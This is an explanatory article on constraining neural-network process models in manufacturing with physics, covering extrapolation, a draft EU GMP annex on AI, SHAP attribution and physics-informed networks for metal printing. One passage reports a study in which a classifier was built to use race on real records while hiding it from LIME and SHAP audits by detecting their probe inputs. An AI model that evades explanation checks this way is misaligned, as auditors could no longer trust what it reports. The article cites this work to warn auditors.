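# Physical constraints on black-box models of manufacturing processes

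## Process models, black boxes and the limits of training data

A process model predicts a result of a manufacturing process from its settings and measurements. A model of a metal printer might predict the temperature of the molten metal from the laser power and scan speed. A model of a hot press might predict the hardness of the part from the furnace temperature and pressing time. Engineers use process models to choose settings before using any material, to correct a process while it runs, and to estimate things that are hard to measure, such as the depth of the melted spot under a laser.

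The traditional process model is mechanistic. It combines the physical or chemical laws that govern the process, such as the conservation of heat or mass, with a few numbers fitted to measurements. Every term stands for something in the process, so engineers can debate it, but many of these models are slow. *Real-time distortion prediction in metallic additive manufacturing* (Tian, Mu and colleagues, 2025) studies how a thin steel wall warps while a welding arc builds it up from wire, layer by layer. The team's simulation divides the wall into small blocks and solves the equations for heat and deformation across them, which took about four hours on a laptop. Simulating the flow of the liquid metal itself takes two or three weeks of computing for one second of printing. Both methods are too slow to control a running machine, so the team trained a neural network on the results of the block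 simulation. The network predicts the next fifteen seconds of warping in milliseconds. A fast model that stands in for a slow simulation or a costly experiment is called a surrogate.

Sometimes there is no theory to use. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) write in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* that industrial engineers almost never know a reactor's kinetics (how fast each reaction runs at a given temperature and mixture) from first principles. A neural network doesn't need a theory. It is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the formula's output is close to the recorded results. Closeness is usually measured by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true values.

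### Few data, bunched together

A model built without theory depends entirely on its training data, and factory data tend to cover a narrow range of conditions. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Knowledge-Guided AI for Inverse Design in Manufacturing* that companies, for practical and economic reasons, run experiments inside established process windows, the ranges of settings that already give good parts. Simulated data are often narrow too, because researchers limit the ranges to save computing. A production line that runs well for a year may yield a hundred thousand records of nearly identical conditions.

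Deliberately disturbing a process would produce data over a wider range of conditions, but plants seldom allow it. Dake and colleagues varied the feeds of a simulated plant by 30 per cent either way, which they note is more than a real plant would typically permit. Faegh, Ghungrad and colleagues (2025) explain in *A review on physics-informed machine learning...* that slow machines and one-off designs keep 3D printing datasets small and expensive. Public data are scarce even for technologies as old as distillation. The first extensive set of measurements from real batch distillation appeared only in 2025, with *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, and came from a small laboratory plant.

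The training range is the span of conditions that the training data cover. Predicting within it is called interpolation, and predicting outside it is called extrapolation. With several inputs, the range is smaller than a list of minimum and maximum values suggests, because a press may have run hot at times and fast at times but never both at once. Extrapolation is even harder for a setting that never varied in the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained networks on a linear relation and found much larger errors outside the data when one input had stayed constant throughout training. This matters in manufacturing because factories hold settings constant once they work.

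### Three complaints about black boxes

A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose computation doesn't give people a usable reason for its predictions. In manufacturing, the term covers three different complaints, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Engineers can inspect all of a black-box model's thousands of weights, but they can't follow how it reaches a prediction, because no weight represents a conductivity or a reaction rate. Lee, Su and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*, list this among the reasons engineers find such models hard to trust when the stakes are high. One common response is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a single prediction.

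Inspecting the weights of a black-box neural network does not show whether it obeys physical laws. An engineer can see from a mass balance that whatever enters a tank must leave it, react or stay inside. To check whether a network respects that rule, engineers can only test its predictions one at a time, and the number of possible predictions is unlimited. *Machine learning for metal additive manufacturing* (Guo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) lists impractical predictions among the consequences of building models without physical intuition.

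Nobody knows where a black-box network stops working, because it returns a number for any input. Its prediction for a furnace 200 degrees hotter than any in the records has as many decimal places as its other predictions. In the same roadmap, Olga Fink and Vinay Sharma call generalisation to new machine configurations and operating conditions without retraining one of the most demanding challenges for surrogate models.

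### A cooling part

An invented example shows how these complaints differ. A part leaves an oven at 200 °C and cools in a room at 20 °C according to T = 20 + 180·exp(−0.1t), with t in minutes. Someone who does not know the formula measures 200, 129.2 and 86.2 °C at 0, 5 and 10 minutes, and wants to predict the temperature at 30 minutes. The table lists several models' predictions, in °C, at one time inside the training range and two outside it.

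| Model | 7.5 min | 15 min | 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true curve | 105 | 60 | 29 |
| Quadratic through the three readings | 104 | 71 | 193 |
| ReLU network, three readings | 108 | 43 | −86 |
| ReLU network, dense readings up to 10 min | 105 | 53 | −46 |
| Any curve that falls and never drops below 20 °C | 86 to 129 | 20 to 86 | 20 to 86 |
| Cooling law fitted to the three readings | 105 | 60 | 29 |
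| The true curve if a fan starts at 10 min | 105 | 44 | 21 |

The quadratic is T = 200 − 16.95t + 0.557t². For the first ten minutes it stays within about a degree of the true temperature. It reaches a minimum of 71 °C a little after minute 15, then predicts that the part, still sitting in a cool room, will heat back up to 193 °C by minute 30. The model has only three coefficients, so an engineer can plot the curve and reject it within a minute. Using a readable model instead of a black box makes the failure easier to catch, but did not prevent it.

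A ReLU network is built from rectified linear units, each of which returns zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. For a network with a single input, the output is a chain of straight segments, and it continues in a straight line after the last bend. Xu and colleagues proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks approach straight lines as they move away from the data. In their experiments with ordinary networks, this happened almost immediately outside the training range. Such a network can continue a straight trend but misses most others.

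Infinitely many networks pass through the same three points, so the straight line the network follows depends on the fit. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) analyses networks with one input and one layer of units. Among the networks that hit every point, those with the smallest weights extend the line through the last two. Here that gives 200 − 14.16t + 5.57·max(0, t − 5), a falling line that becomes less steep at five minutes, when its one unit switches on. It reaches −86 °C at minute 30. The paper does not settle whether ordinary training always ends at such a network, though a mild penalty on large weights pushes training that way.

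Even with many more readings, the forecast can be badly wrong. If the thermometer had logged every second of those ten minutes, giving six hundred readings instead of three, the last two would give the slope of the true curve at minute ten, about −6.6 degrees a minute. The line would then reach −46 °C, still 66 degrees colder than the room. Using units with a smooth bend does not necessarily prevent this kind of error. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measured network of GELU units (rounded-off ReLUs) that diverged on both sides of the data, although a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other.

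A hot part left in a room only gets cooler, and never cooler than the room. The first fact is a monotonicity constraint, which requires the output to only rise, or only fall, as a given input rises. The second sets a minimum temperature. Together they rule out the quadratic and both straight lines, but they allow any value from 20 to 86 °C at minute 30. Adding a third fact, that the cooling keeps slowing down, doesn't narrow this range. A curve can go flat at 86 °C right after the last reading, or continue along its old line to 20 °C and stay there, and satisfy all three constraints either way. The prediction within this range therefore depends on how the network happens to behave beyond its data.

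The cooling law provides much more information. The part loses heat in proportion to how far its temperature is above the room's, dT/dt = −k(T − room), so the only unknowns are the starting temperature, the room temperature and the constant k. Three readings are enough to determine them. The excess over room temperature must shrink by the same factor every five minutes, so (129.2 − room)/(200 − room) equals (86.2 − room)/(129.2 − room), which gives a room temperature of about 20 °C and a factor of 0.607. Six such steps reduce an excess of 180 degrees to 9, so the forecast is 29 °C. It is somewhat sensitive to measurement error, since a last reading one degree too high would raise the forecast by about five degrees.

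Then somebody switches on a fan at minute ten and k doubles. Heat still leaves in proportion to the excess, so the form of the law survives, but its constant is wrong. At minute 15 the fitted law gives 60 °C for a part that is really at 44. Meanwhile "falling, never below 20 °C" is as true as before, and as vague. This trade runs through all attempts to put physics into process models. A weak requirement holds under most changes and pins down little, while a strong one gives a sharp forecast for as long as its constants hold. (A spray of water at 10 °C would break even the floor.)

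### A good fit inside the range

The study by Dake and colleagues is strong evidence that a network can be unsafe even within its training range. They simulated a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues, and recorded its concentrations under 200 random patterns of settings, keeping 30 per cent of them back for validation. On the rest they trained two kinds of model, each from 20 random starting points. One was a hybrid model, a mechanistic model in which a learned part supplies a term or a correction. Its material balances were fixed, and small networks supplied the two reaction rates. The other was a network for the whole reactor, with no balances in it. On the validation data, the hybrid's typical error was about 2 per cent of the mean concentration and the black box's about 5 per cent. The 20 versions of each model also agreed closely with one another, so an engineer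 would have approved both models.

They then used each model to find the most profitable settings within the ranges covered by the training data, and calculated the simulated plant's profit at those settings. The worst hybrid lost about 30 per cent of the best possible profit, and the worst black box lost more than 50 per cent. The hybrid's concentrations had matched, but its reaction rates, which a plant does not normally measure, differed from the true ones, and its predicted profit had false peaks.

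In one control from the same study, the networks learned from the rates directly and found the right optimum, so they had the capacity to represent the chemistry. In the other, a rate law of the correct algebraic form, with nine constants fitted to about 0.25 per cent of the data, lost at most 1.3 per cent of the profit even with noisy readings. Knowing the form of the law helped more in this study than having 400 times as much data. The comparison somewhat favours the formula, though, because the simulated plant followed that same rate law, which real processes do not follow so exactly.

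### Where physics can enter

Mechanistic and learned models have nearly opposite weaknesses. In *Data-Model Fusion Methods and Applications Toward Smart Manufacturing and Digital Engineering*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe mechanistic models as dependent on assumptions that may be imprecise or missing, and learned models as needing large amounts of data and being hard to interpret. Many researchers have therefore tried to combine the two. Faegh and colleagues sort these attempts by whether the physics goes into the inputs, the structure or the training objective. For manufacturing, it is useful to divide them further, into five groups.

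The easiest way to impose a physical rule is to add a penalty during training. The network minimises its error on the data plus a weight λ times the amount by which its predictions break the rule. This is a soft constraint, so the trained model may still violate it. For the cooling part, the penalty would apply whenever the predicted temperature rises or falls below 20 °C at a set of chosen times, including some after minute ten. No readings are needed at those times. Mukherjee and Zavala (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Machine Learning for Chemical Engineering*, warn that the two parts of the objective can conflict, which makes training slow and sensitive to the choice of λ. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) uses this method, with the error in a governing equation at chosen points as the penalty.

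Physics can also be built into the structure of the model as a hard constraint, a rule that no setting of the weights can break. One can pass the network's output through a function that never returns less than 20, move each raw prediction to the nearest value that satisfies a balance, or build a hybrid in which the network supplies only k and the cooling law gives the rest. The guarantee covers only the rule, as the 30 per cent loss of the vinyl acetate hybrid shows. Hard constraints also do not reliably improve accuracy. *A systematic comparison of hard- and soft-constrained physics-informed molecular machine learning* (2026) tested hard and soft constraints on the boiling behaviour of pure substances, using the Clapeyron equation, which ties vapour pressure to the heat of evaporation. The predictions were about equally good, but those of the hard-constrained model obeyed the equation more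 closely.

Two further methods use a simulation to guide the network. In one, the network receives the simulation's result as an extra input alongside the machine settings and learns to correct it, so the simulation must be run for every new prediction. In the other, pre-training, the network first learns from many simulated runs and then adjusts its weights to the few real measurements, so no simulation is needed once the model is in use. Neither method guarantees that the model will follow the physics in the simulation, since the correction or the later adjustment can undo it.

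Last, one can drop the network and choose a formula, as with the cooling law. Everything then rests on having the right one.

Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan (2020), in *Physics-Informed and Hybrid Machine Learning in Additive Manufacturing*, compared the penalty, the extra inputs and the pre-training on fused filament fabrication, in which a printer melts a plastic thread and lays it down in parallel lines that must fuse with their neighbours. They printed 39 parts, cut them open and measured the bond width and the porosity (the share of empty space) under a microscope, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks trained on up to 20 parts predicted the other 19. With all 20, the plain network had an RMSE of 0.025, compared with 0.021 with the penalty, 0.020 with pre-training on 1,525 simulated runs, and 0.024 with the extra inputs. These differences are small, since repeated trainings varied by about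 0.005. The penalty and pre-training helped more with only four training parts, reducing the RMSE from 0.101 to 0.055 and 0.058 respectively. The extra inputs, which hardly helped at any training-set size, gave 0.098. The plain network also predicted a porosity of −0.025 for one part, which is physically impossible. The penalty removed such violations from the test predictions, while pre-training only reduced them.

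### What to ask of a process case

Claims that physics improved a process model are common, and four questions bring out how much each is worth.

The filament study used a soft constraint, so its model could break the rule on another part even though it did not on the study's 19 parts. A hard constraint guarantees only the rule it enforces. For example, a model can conserve mass exactly and still get every reaction rate wrong.

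Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan tested their models within the training range. The 39 parts came from only 20 distinct combinations of settings, with nozzle temperatures between 210 and 260 °C and speeds between 15 and 46 mm/s in both training and test. They write that their models generalise to configurations unseen in training, but the test covers interpolation and cannot show how the penalty would affect predictions at 280 °C. In the cooling example, every model in the table also gave reasonable predictions at 7.5 minutes.

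Tian and colleagues tested their warping model against the same kind of simulation that trained it. They had calibrated that simulation on real walls, but the error they report is still only the distance from the simulation. It leaves out the simulation's own error, which can be larger. In the filament study, the mechanistic model itself had an RMSE of 0.112 against the measured parts, and a network trained only to imitate it had an RMSE of 0.362. Mukherjee and Zavala complain that the field's test problems are mostly textbook equations, simplified reactors and synthetic data, which rarely contain the noise and interacting parts of a real plant.

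Researchers need to compare a constrained network with an unconstrained one, trained with the same care on the same data, to see whether the physics contributed anything, and with the purely mechanistic model to see whether the learning did. Leaving out either comparison can make a modest result look large. Compared with the mechanistic model alone, the filament network with the penalty seems to cut the error by four fifths, but the plain network achieves nearly all of that reduction without the penalty.

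## What a draft European rule asks of an AI model in medicine manufacturing

Medicine makers need evidence that will satisfy an inspector before a process model may influence what patients receive. Inspectors in the EU judge factories against a guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which has numbered annexes on special topics. *Annex 22*, a six-page draft of a new annex on artificial intelligence, shows fairly concretely what an auditor would ask about a trained model. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of medicine inspectorates, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

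The draft went out for comment from 7 July to 7 October 2025. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments in its notes of a February meeting with industry and expected a final document by the end of the year. EMA's *3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission. Outside experts presented evidence at a workshop on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group reviewed it in closed session on 1 July. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the text as a consultation draft whose wording may change.

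### Which models it covers

The draft applies to models that learned their task from data and that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They must be static, meaning their weights don't change during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs. Most neural-network process models meet both requirements once training ends. A network that reports uncertainty, such as "450, give or take 10", is also deterministic if it always gives the same answer for the same part. The drafters advise against using models that keep learning, or generative AI such as chatbots, in any critical application.

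The ban on learning during use also affects models that contain physics. When the fan came on in the cooling example, an engineer could have repaired the forecast by letting the model re-estimate the cooling constant k from the latest readings. Only that number, which has a physical meaning, would change, but the model would still be learning during use, so the ban would probably apply. The boundary between AI models and ordinary formulas is also unclear. An engineer writes the cooling law by hand but fits its constants to data, so the law is partly programmed and partly trained.

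This part of the draft may well change. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* notice includes workshop questions on how the annex could accommodate adaptive models and how manufacturers should validate them. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked the drafters to allow such models in critical uses under risk-based controls. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said in O'Connell's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters were considering whether to judge models by their impact on product quality and patients instead.

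### What the manufacturer has to show

Before acceptance testing begins, an expert in the process has to approve a description of the model's task and of all the inputs it will meet, including rare ones. The drafters call this range of inputs the sample space. If it is wider than the range of the training data, the model will extrapolate in ordinary use. The draft has no section on training data, which, according to O'Connell, most of the comments asked for. It relies instead on the test data, which must represent the whole sample space, to reveal the gap. Such data are difficult to collect for a plant with few records of rare cases. ISPE also worried that inspectors might read "full sample space" as a demand to test every possible input.

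The same expert sets the acceptance criteria in advance, and the model must do at least as well as whatever it replaces. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people a model would replace. The draft's example metrics, such as the share of defective products caught, suit models that accept or reject products, but ISPE noted that models predicting a number need measures such as RMSE.

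Developers must never have used the test data, and anyone who has had access to them should stay out of training or work on it only alongside a colleague who has not. When the data come from physical objects, those objects should normally not have been used to develop the model. This would stop a developer from testing on a tablet or pressed part already used in training, but it would allow a test on a new part made at the same settings. Independent test data therefore don't guarantee a test outside the training range, unless the sample space extends beyond it.

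The drafters also discourage generated test data, giving data from generative AI as an example without mentioning simulations. If inspectors apply the clause to simulations too, a surrogate tested only against the simulation that produced its training data, like the warping model for welded walls, would need a strong justification or test data from some measured parts.

The draft says the system should, where applicable, log a confidence score with each prediction, and that the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided" when the score falls below a set threshold. A network that predicts hardness has no such score unless its developers add one. ISPE proposed limiting the logging to classifiers, which would weaken the draft for process models, where the logging is needed. Agreement among several trained networks is a poor substitute for a confidence score, since the vinyl acetate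 models agreed closely but were wrong about the best settings.

Once the model is in use, the manufacturer has to check regularly that its inputs remain within the sample space and that its accuracy has not dropped. The input check would miss the fan in the cooling example, because time was the model's only input and minute 15 is the same input with or without a fan. The manufacturer must also formally assess whether any change to the process calls for retesting the model, which could catch the fan if somebody reports it. Otherwise, the accuracy check could reveal the error, but only when somebody measures the parts.

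The draft addresses the opacity of black-box models through feature attribution. During testing, the system should record which inputs contributed to each decision, using techniques such as SHAP or LIME where applicable. Someone then has to review whether those inputs are relevant and appropriate before the test results are approved. ISPE proposed new wording for more than a dozen clauses, but not for the two that set these requirements.

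### How Shapley attribution works

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one part and the prediction at a reference setting. The method starts from the reference, switches the inputs to the part's actual values one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. An input's effect can depend on which others have already switched, so the method averages its effect over every possible order.

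For a model with n inputs, let v(S) be the prediction when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the rest stay at the reference. The score of input i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other inputs and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference. Twenty inputs already give about a million sets, so the software usually estimates the sum, and it usually averages over many reference records instead of using one. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) takes another route and fits a simple model to the black box's predictions in the neighbourhood of one case.

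A hypothetical model predicts the hardness of a steel part, in Vickers units (HV), from the furnace temperature and the handling time. In press hardening, a hot sheet moves from a furnace to a cold press, which shapes and rapidly cools it. Handling time is how long the sheet spends in the air between the two. If the sheet cools too much in the air, softer steel forms before the press closes, so longer handling should lower the hardness or leave it unchanged.

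| Furnace | Handling | Predicted hardness | Temperature score | Handling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Hotter | Reference | 470 | +20 | 0 |
| Reference | Longer | 440 | 0 | −10 |
| Hotter | Longer | 480 | +30 | 0 |

In the last row, switching the temperature first adds 20 HV, and switching it second adds 40 (from 440 to 480), so its score is 30. Switching the handling time first subtracts 10, and switching it second adds 10 (from 470 to 480), so its score is 0. An input with no effect on the model's output would also score 0.

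When the furnace is hot, the model wrongly predicts a harder part after a longer handling time. An auditor who knows metallurgy would reject the model for this, but the error isn't visible in the table. Handling time scores 0, 0, −10 and 0 across the four settings, which would suggest that it occasionally lowers hardness, as it should.

The result depends on the reference. With the hot furnace and short handling as the reference, handling time scores +10 for the last row, which makes the fault obvious. Averaging over all four settings as references gives +2.5, which is still positive and so reveals the fault, but is a quarter of the size. Some software also reports interactions separately, and would split the last row into +20 for temperature alone, −10 for handling time alone and +20 for the two together. A reviewer could find the fault from this split, but only by asking for it and noticing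 that the joint effect outweighs that of handling time alone. The draft's wording would allow a manufacturer to submit only the plain scores.

Checking the predictions directly is easier. An engineer can hold the furnace temperature fixed, increase the handling time and see how the predicted hardness changes. Testing a hundred temperatures and a hundred handling times takes ten thousand predictions, which a small network computes in seconds. With ten inputs, a grid that fine would need 10²⁰ predictions, so for models with many inputs the engineer has to sample and may miss the region where the predictions are wrong.

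### Inputs that move together

Attribution becomes less reliable when inputs are correlated, as they usually are in a factory. Suppose two thermometers in the same furnace always agree. One model adds 0.4 HV for every degree the first thermometer reads above 900 °C and ignores the second. Another model does the same with the average of the two. For a part heated to 950 °C, both predict 20 HV above the reference, and their predictions match on every record from the plant.

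Switching one thermometer at a time gives scores of 20 and 0 for the first model, and 10 and 10 for the second. These scores correctly describe the two formulas, and the difference matters because if the second thermometer starts to read 50 degrees low, the first model's prediction won't change but the second's will drop by 10 HV. To get these scores, though, the software had to compute the predicted hardness with one thermometer at 950 °C and the other at 900 °C, which never happened in the data. This is harmless for these simple formulas, but a neural network's prediction there is an extrapolation, as arbitrary as those the cooling curves showed.

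Alternatively, the software can fill in the missing reading with a value that normally accompanies the known one. It then never tests either model on impossible furnace conditions, but it gives the two thermometers scores of 10 and 10 in both models. The second thermometer therefore gets half of the credit even in the model that does not use it.

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) tested the usual shortcut of treating inputs as independent. They simulated data for which they could calculate the correct scores under the second definition, and found that the shortcut could be badly misleading when inputs were correlated, even for a linear model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) deliberately exploited the same weakness. They built a classifier for court records that used race to classify real people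 but ignored it whenever it detected the artificial records that these methods create. The explanations often gave an irrelevant input as the main reason. Neither team used factory data, and a medicine maker has little motive to deceive itself, but the second result matters for an auditor who receives both a model and its explanations from a supplier.

### Explaining afterwards or starting with a readable model

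The case for attribution is strongest when a model depends on something that should not matter. Suppose the hardness model's largest attribution scores go to a thermometer in the factory hall. Perhaps the plant changed its steel supplier in summer, and the network learned to associate warm halls with harder parts. Its test error could be very low as long as warm weather still coincided with the new supplier. An engineer who saw the scores would know within minutes to ask why the model relied on the hall temperature.

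In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a similar case in medicine manufacturing, involving a tool that rated the risk of incidents from written reports. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the client also used it at a packaging site. It rated incidents low or medium when their reports lacked words such as "sterile", though some deserved a high rating. Quality staff approved every rating because each looked plausible on its own. Reviewers found the fault when they compared several months of ratings between sites. Attribution could have pointed to the missing words earlier, but staff would still have had to recognise that a packaging report would not normally contain them.

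In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues for using models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be the same model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also holds that readable models often predict about as well as black boxes when the inputs are meaningful quantities. Furnace temperatures and handling times are quantities of this kind.

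For process models with a handful of inputs, this argument is hard to answer. An auditor with a readable hardness formula could see the handling time's effect reverse as the furnace gets hotter, without choosing a reference setting. A plot would show that a formula was wrong, as it did for the cooling part's quadratic. But it is difficult to get a formula that is accurate enough. Attribution remains useful where nobody has a formula, for instance when a camera inspects vials or when the manufacturer has bought a finished model. The drafters do not require a readable model, though one would make their review of features much easier.

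### What a physical constraint can contribute

A third option is to leave the network unreadable and restrict what it can predict. This would help most with the review of features. If the hardness model had a hard monotonicity constraint on handling time, it could never predict a harder part after a longer wait, whatever the other inputs were. The auditor would then have a guarantee covering untested predictions, which neither attribution nor a grid of trial predictions can provide for ten inputs. With a soft constraint, the manufacturer would still have to search for violations. In either case, the process expert should justify the rule and state where it holds. A wrong rule built in as a hard constraint would make the model wrong in the same direction everywhere.

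A manufacturer could also add the constraints to the acceptance criteria, requiring no violations as well as a maximum RMSE. The plain filament network would then fail because it predicts negative porosity, even though its average error is small.

Physical constraints could also help with confidence scores if somebody calculates the bounds they imply. For the cooling part at minute 30, the two simple rules allowed a range of 66 degrees, which is a good reason to return "undecided". The constrained network by itself still returns one number and doesn't show how wide that range is.

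The draft's other demands are for evidence about the particular factory, which physical laws cannot supply. A hybrid model with exact material balances would need the same independent test data as a black box. Someone would also have to measure how well the existing process performs, report changes such as a new fan, and verify the laboratory hardness values used to judge the model.

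## Metal 3D printing: training a network on the heat equation

A rule such as "never below room temperature" only excludes bad predictions. When engineers know the whole equation that governs a process, they can try to train a network on that equation, with few measurements or none. Metal printing is a natural place to try this because physicists have known the equation for heat flow for two centuries, but nobody can directly measure the temperature inside a part while a laser is melting it.

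In laser powder bed fusion, the machine spreads a thin layer of metal powder, a laser melts the part's cross-section into it line by line, and the machine spreads the next layer. The laser creates a small moving puddle of molten metal called the melt pool. If the pool is too shallow, the new layer does not fuse with the one below and leaves gaps. How fast the metal cools behind the pool affects the size of its grains and whether it cracks. In benchmark tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in 2018, the metal cooled at roughly a million degrees per second. An engineer who knew the temperature field, the temperature at every point and moment, could predict much of this before printing. However, cameras record only the surface, and detailed simulations are slow.

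### Scoring a network without the right answers

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) for this problem takes a position (x, y, z) and a time t and returns the temperature T there. Training it requires some way to score a prediction when nobody knows the right answer. The heat equation provides one:

ρc ∂T/∂t = k (∂²T/∂x² + ∂²T/∂y² + ∂²T/∂z²)

Here ρ is the metal's density, c its heat capacity (the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree) and k its thermal conductivity. The left side is the rate at which a small piece of metal stores heat as it warms. The right side is the net rate at which heat flows into that piece from the surrounding metal.

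A network is a formula, so software can compute its exact slopes and curvatures at any point. Putting these into the equation and subtracting one side from the other gives the residual, which is zero wherever the predicted temperatures obey the equation. For example, the ReLU network fitted to the cooling part's three readings predicted −86 °C at minute 30, with the temperature still falling by 8.6 degrees a minute. By the cooling law, a part at −86 °C in a 20 °C room must warm by 10.6 degrees a minute, so the residual is about 19 degrees a minute. With a known cooling constant, a penalty on this residual would have pushed the curve back up.

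The heat equation does not settle the temperature by itself, since a plate that nobody heats obeys it too. The network also needs the initial condition and the boundary conditions, which describe the start and the surfaces. Lee and Jeong (2026), in *Material-Agnostic Zero-Shot Thermal Inference for Metal Additive Manufacturing*, used a bare metal plate 40 mm long, 10 mm wide and 6 mm thick. A 500-watt laser crosses the top at 10 mm per second for three seconds, and the metal absorbs 40 per cent of its power. The whole plate starts at 300 K (27 °C), and the underside stays there. On the top surface,

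k ∂T/∂n = q − h(T − 300) − eσ(T⁴ − 300⁴)

where n points out of the plate and q is the laser's heat, which fades from the centre of the beam like a bell curve. The other two terms are the losses to the air and to radiation. So the heat entering the metal equals what the laser delivers minus what escapes. The sides follow the same condition without the laser.

Training then minimises a weighted sum of three average squared errors:

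L = w₁ · (heat equation) + w₂ · (surfaces) + w₃ · (start)

Lee and Jeong evaluated these terms at 416,874 sample points inside the plate, 137,555 on its surfaces and 909 at the start, packing the points more densely near the beam. Following an earlier study, they gave the first two terms a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 0.0001. No term compares a prediction with a known temperature. They ran a simulation only to test the finished network.

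For a PINN trained like this, the training range is wherever somebody has placed sample points, and placing them costs nothing but computing time.

All three terms are soft constraints, and minimising them together is known to be difficult. In particular, training can get stuck on a network that predicts 300 K everywhere. This solution has no residual at the interior points and satisfies the conditions at the start, on the underside and on the sides. It is wrong only on the top surface, around the beam. To avoid this solution, Lee and Jeong gave the surface conditions more weight during the first 200 rounds of training and added a small offset to the output.

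### From one weld line to many metals

In *Machine learning for metal additive manufacturing: Predicting temperature and melt pool fluid dynamics*, Zhu, Liu and Yan (2020) were, to their knowledge, the first to apply a PINN to metal printing in three dimensions. Their network predicted temperature as well as the flow of the liquid metal from 0 to 2 milliseconds. It was trained on residuals for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy at 788,651 sample points, and on temperatures and velocities from a finite-element simulation between 1.2 and 1.5 milliseconds. Only a simpler one-dimensional example in the same paper, molten aluminium freezing against a graphite mould, used no simulated data.

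That simpler example also compared two ways of fixing the temperature at an edge. The usual way is a penalty. The alternative is a hard constraint: the output blends the prescribed temperature with the network's own value, and at the edge itself the blend consists entirely of the prescribed one. The hard version trained faster and gave more accurate temperatures. (Models of chemical plants can impose material balances exactly in a similar spirit.)

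Zhu, Liu and Yan checked their three-dimensional predictions against NIST's measurements, which is rare in this field. At three laser settings, the measured melt pools were 659, 782 and 754 micrometres long. The PINN predicted 595, 740 and 733, and the simulation that supplied its data gave 584, 744 and 727. For cooling rates, the PINN came within about 8 per cent of the measurement at two settings and was 38 per cent too high at the slowest scan, where the simulation was 29 per cent too high. The network reproduced much of the simulation's error. Zhu and colleagues did not train a plain network on the same data, so it is hard to say what the conservation laws added. By 2 milliseconds the pool was moving with the laser without changing shape, which probably made it easier to predict from the earlier window.

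Each of those networks covers one metal at one laser setting, so a new alloy requires retraining. Lee and Jeong wanted one network for all metals, so they added density, heat capacity and conductivity to the inputs, an approach called a parametric PINN. At each training step they drew a random hypothetical metal, with a density between 3,000 and 10,000 kg/m³, a heat capacity between 300 and 1,000 J/(kg·K) and a conductivity between 3 and 50 W/(m·K), and penalised the residuals for that metal. They kept the laser's power, speed and path fixed.

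Lee and Jeong made two changes to the usual design. The first was to how the material properties enter the network. An ordinary parametric PINN feeds all seven inputs into its first layer, which computes weighted sums of them. But in the heat equation, the conductivity multiplies the curvature of the temperature field. They therefore gave the material properties their own small branch, separate from the branch for position and time, and joined the two in a third network. They interpret the material branch as scaling and shifting the pattern that the other branch produces, although the design does not force it to do so.

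The other change concerns the size of the output. The temperature rise under the beam differs enormously between metals, and a network that must produce both small and huge numbers trains badly. Daniel Rosenthal's formula from welding theory estimates how large the rise will be. It treats the laser as a single moving point of heat. At the point itself the predicted temperature would be infinite, so Lee and Jeong take the value one beam radius behind it, which is

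T_max = ηP / (2πkr)

where ηP is the absorbed power and r the beam radius. With 200 watts absorbed and a radius of 1.5 mm, this is about 21,200 divided by the conductivity. A titanium alloy with a conductivity of 6.7 gets a rise of about 3,170 K, and stainless steel, at 16, gets about 1,330 K. The model's prediction is then

T = 300 + 1.5 · T_max · softplus(network)

The softplus function turns any number into a positive one, so the predicted temperature cannot fall below 300 K. The factor of 1.5 compensates for the formula's underestimate of the peak, which the researchers acknowledge.

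### What made the training work

Lee and Jeong removed these pieces one at a time, and the results show that the equation does little by itself. They measured the relative L² error, which is the root of the summed squared errors divided by the root of the summed squared temperatures in kelvin. For the titanium alloy, the full method had an error of 2.71 per cent. Without any scaling of the output, the error was 78 per cent. With the 300 K floor but no scale, it was 38.59 per cent in all five training runs, because each had collapsed to the solution in which the laser has no effect.

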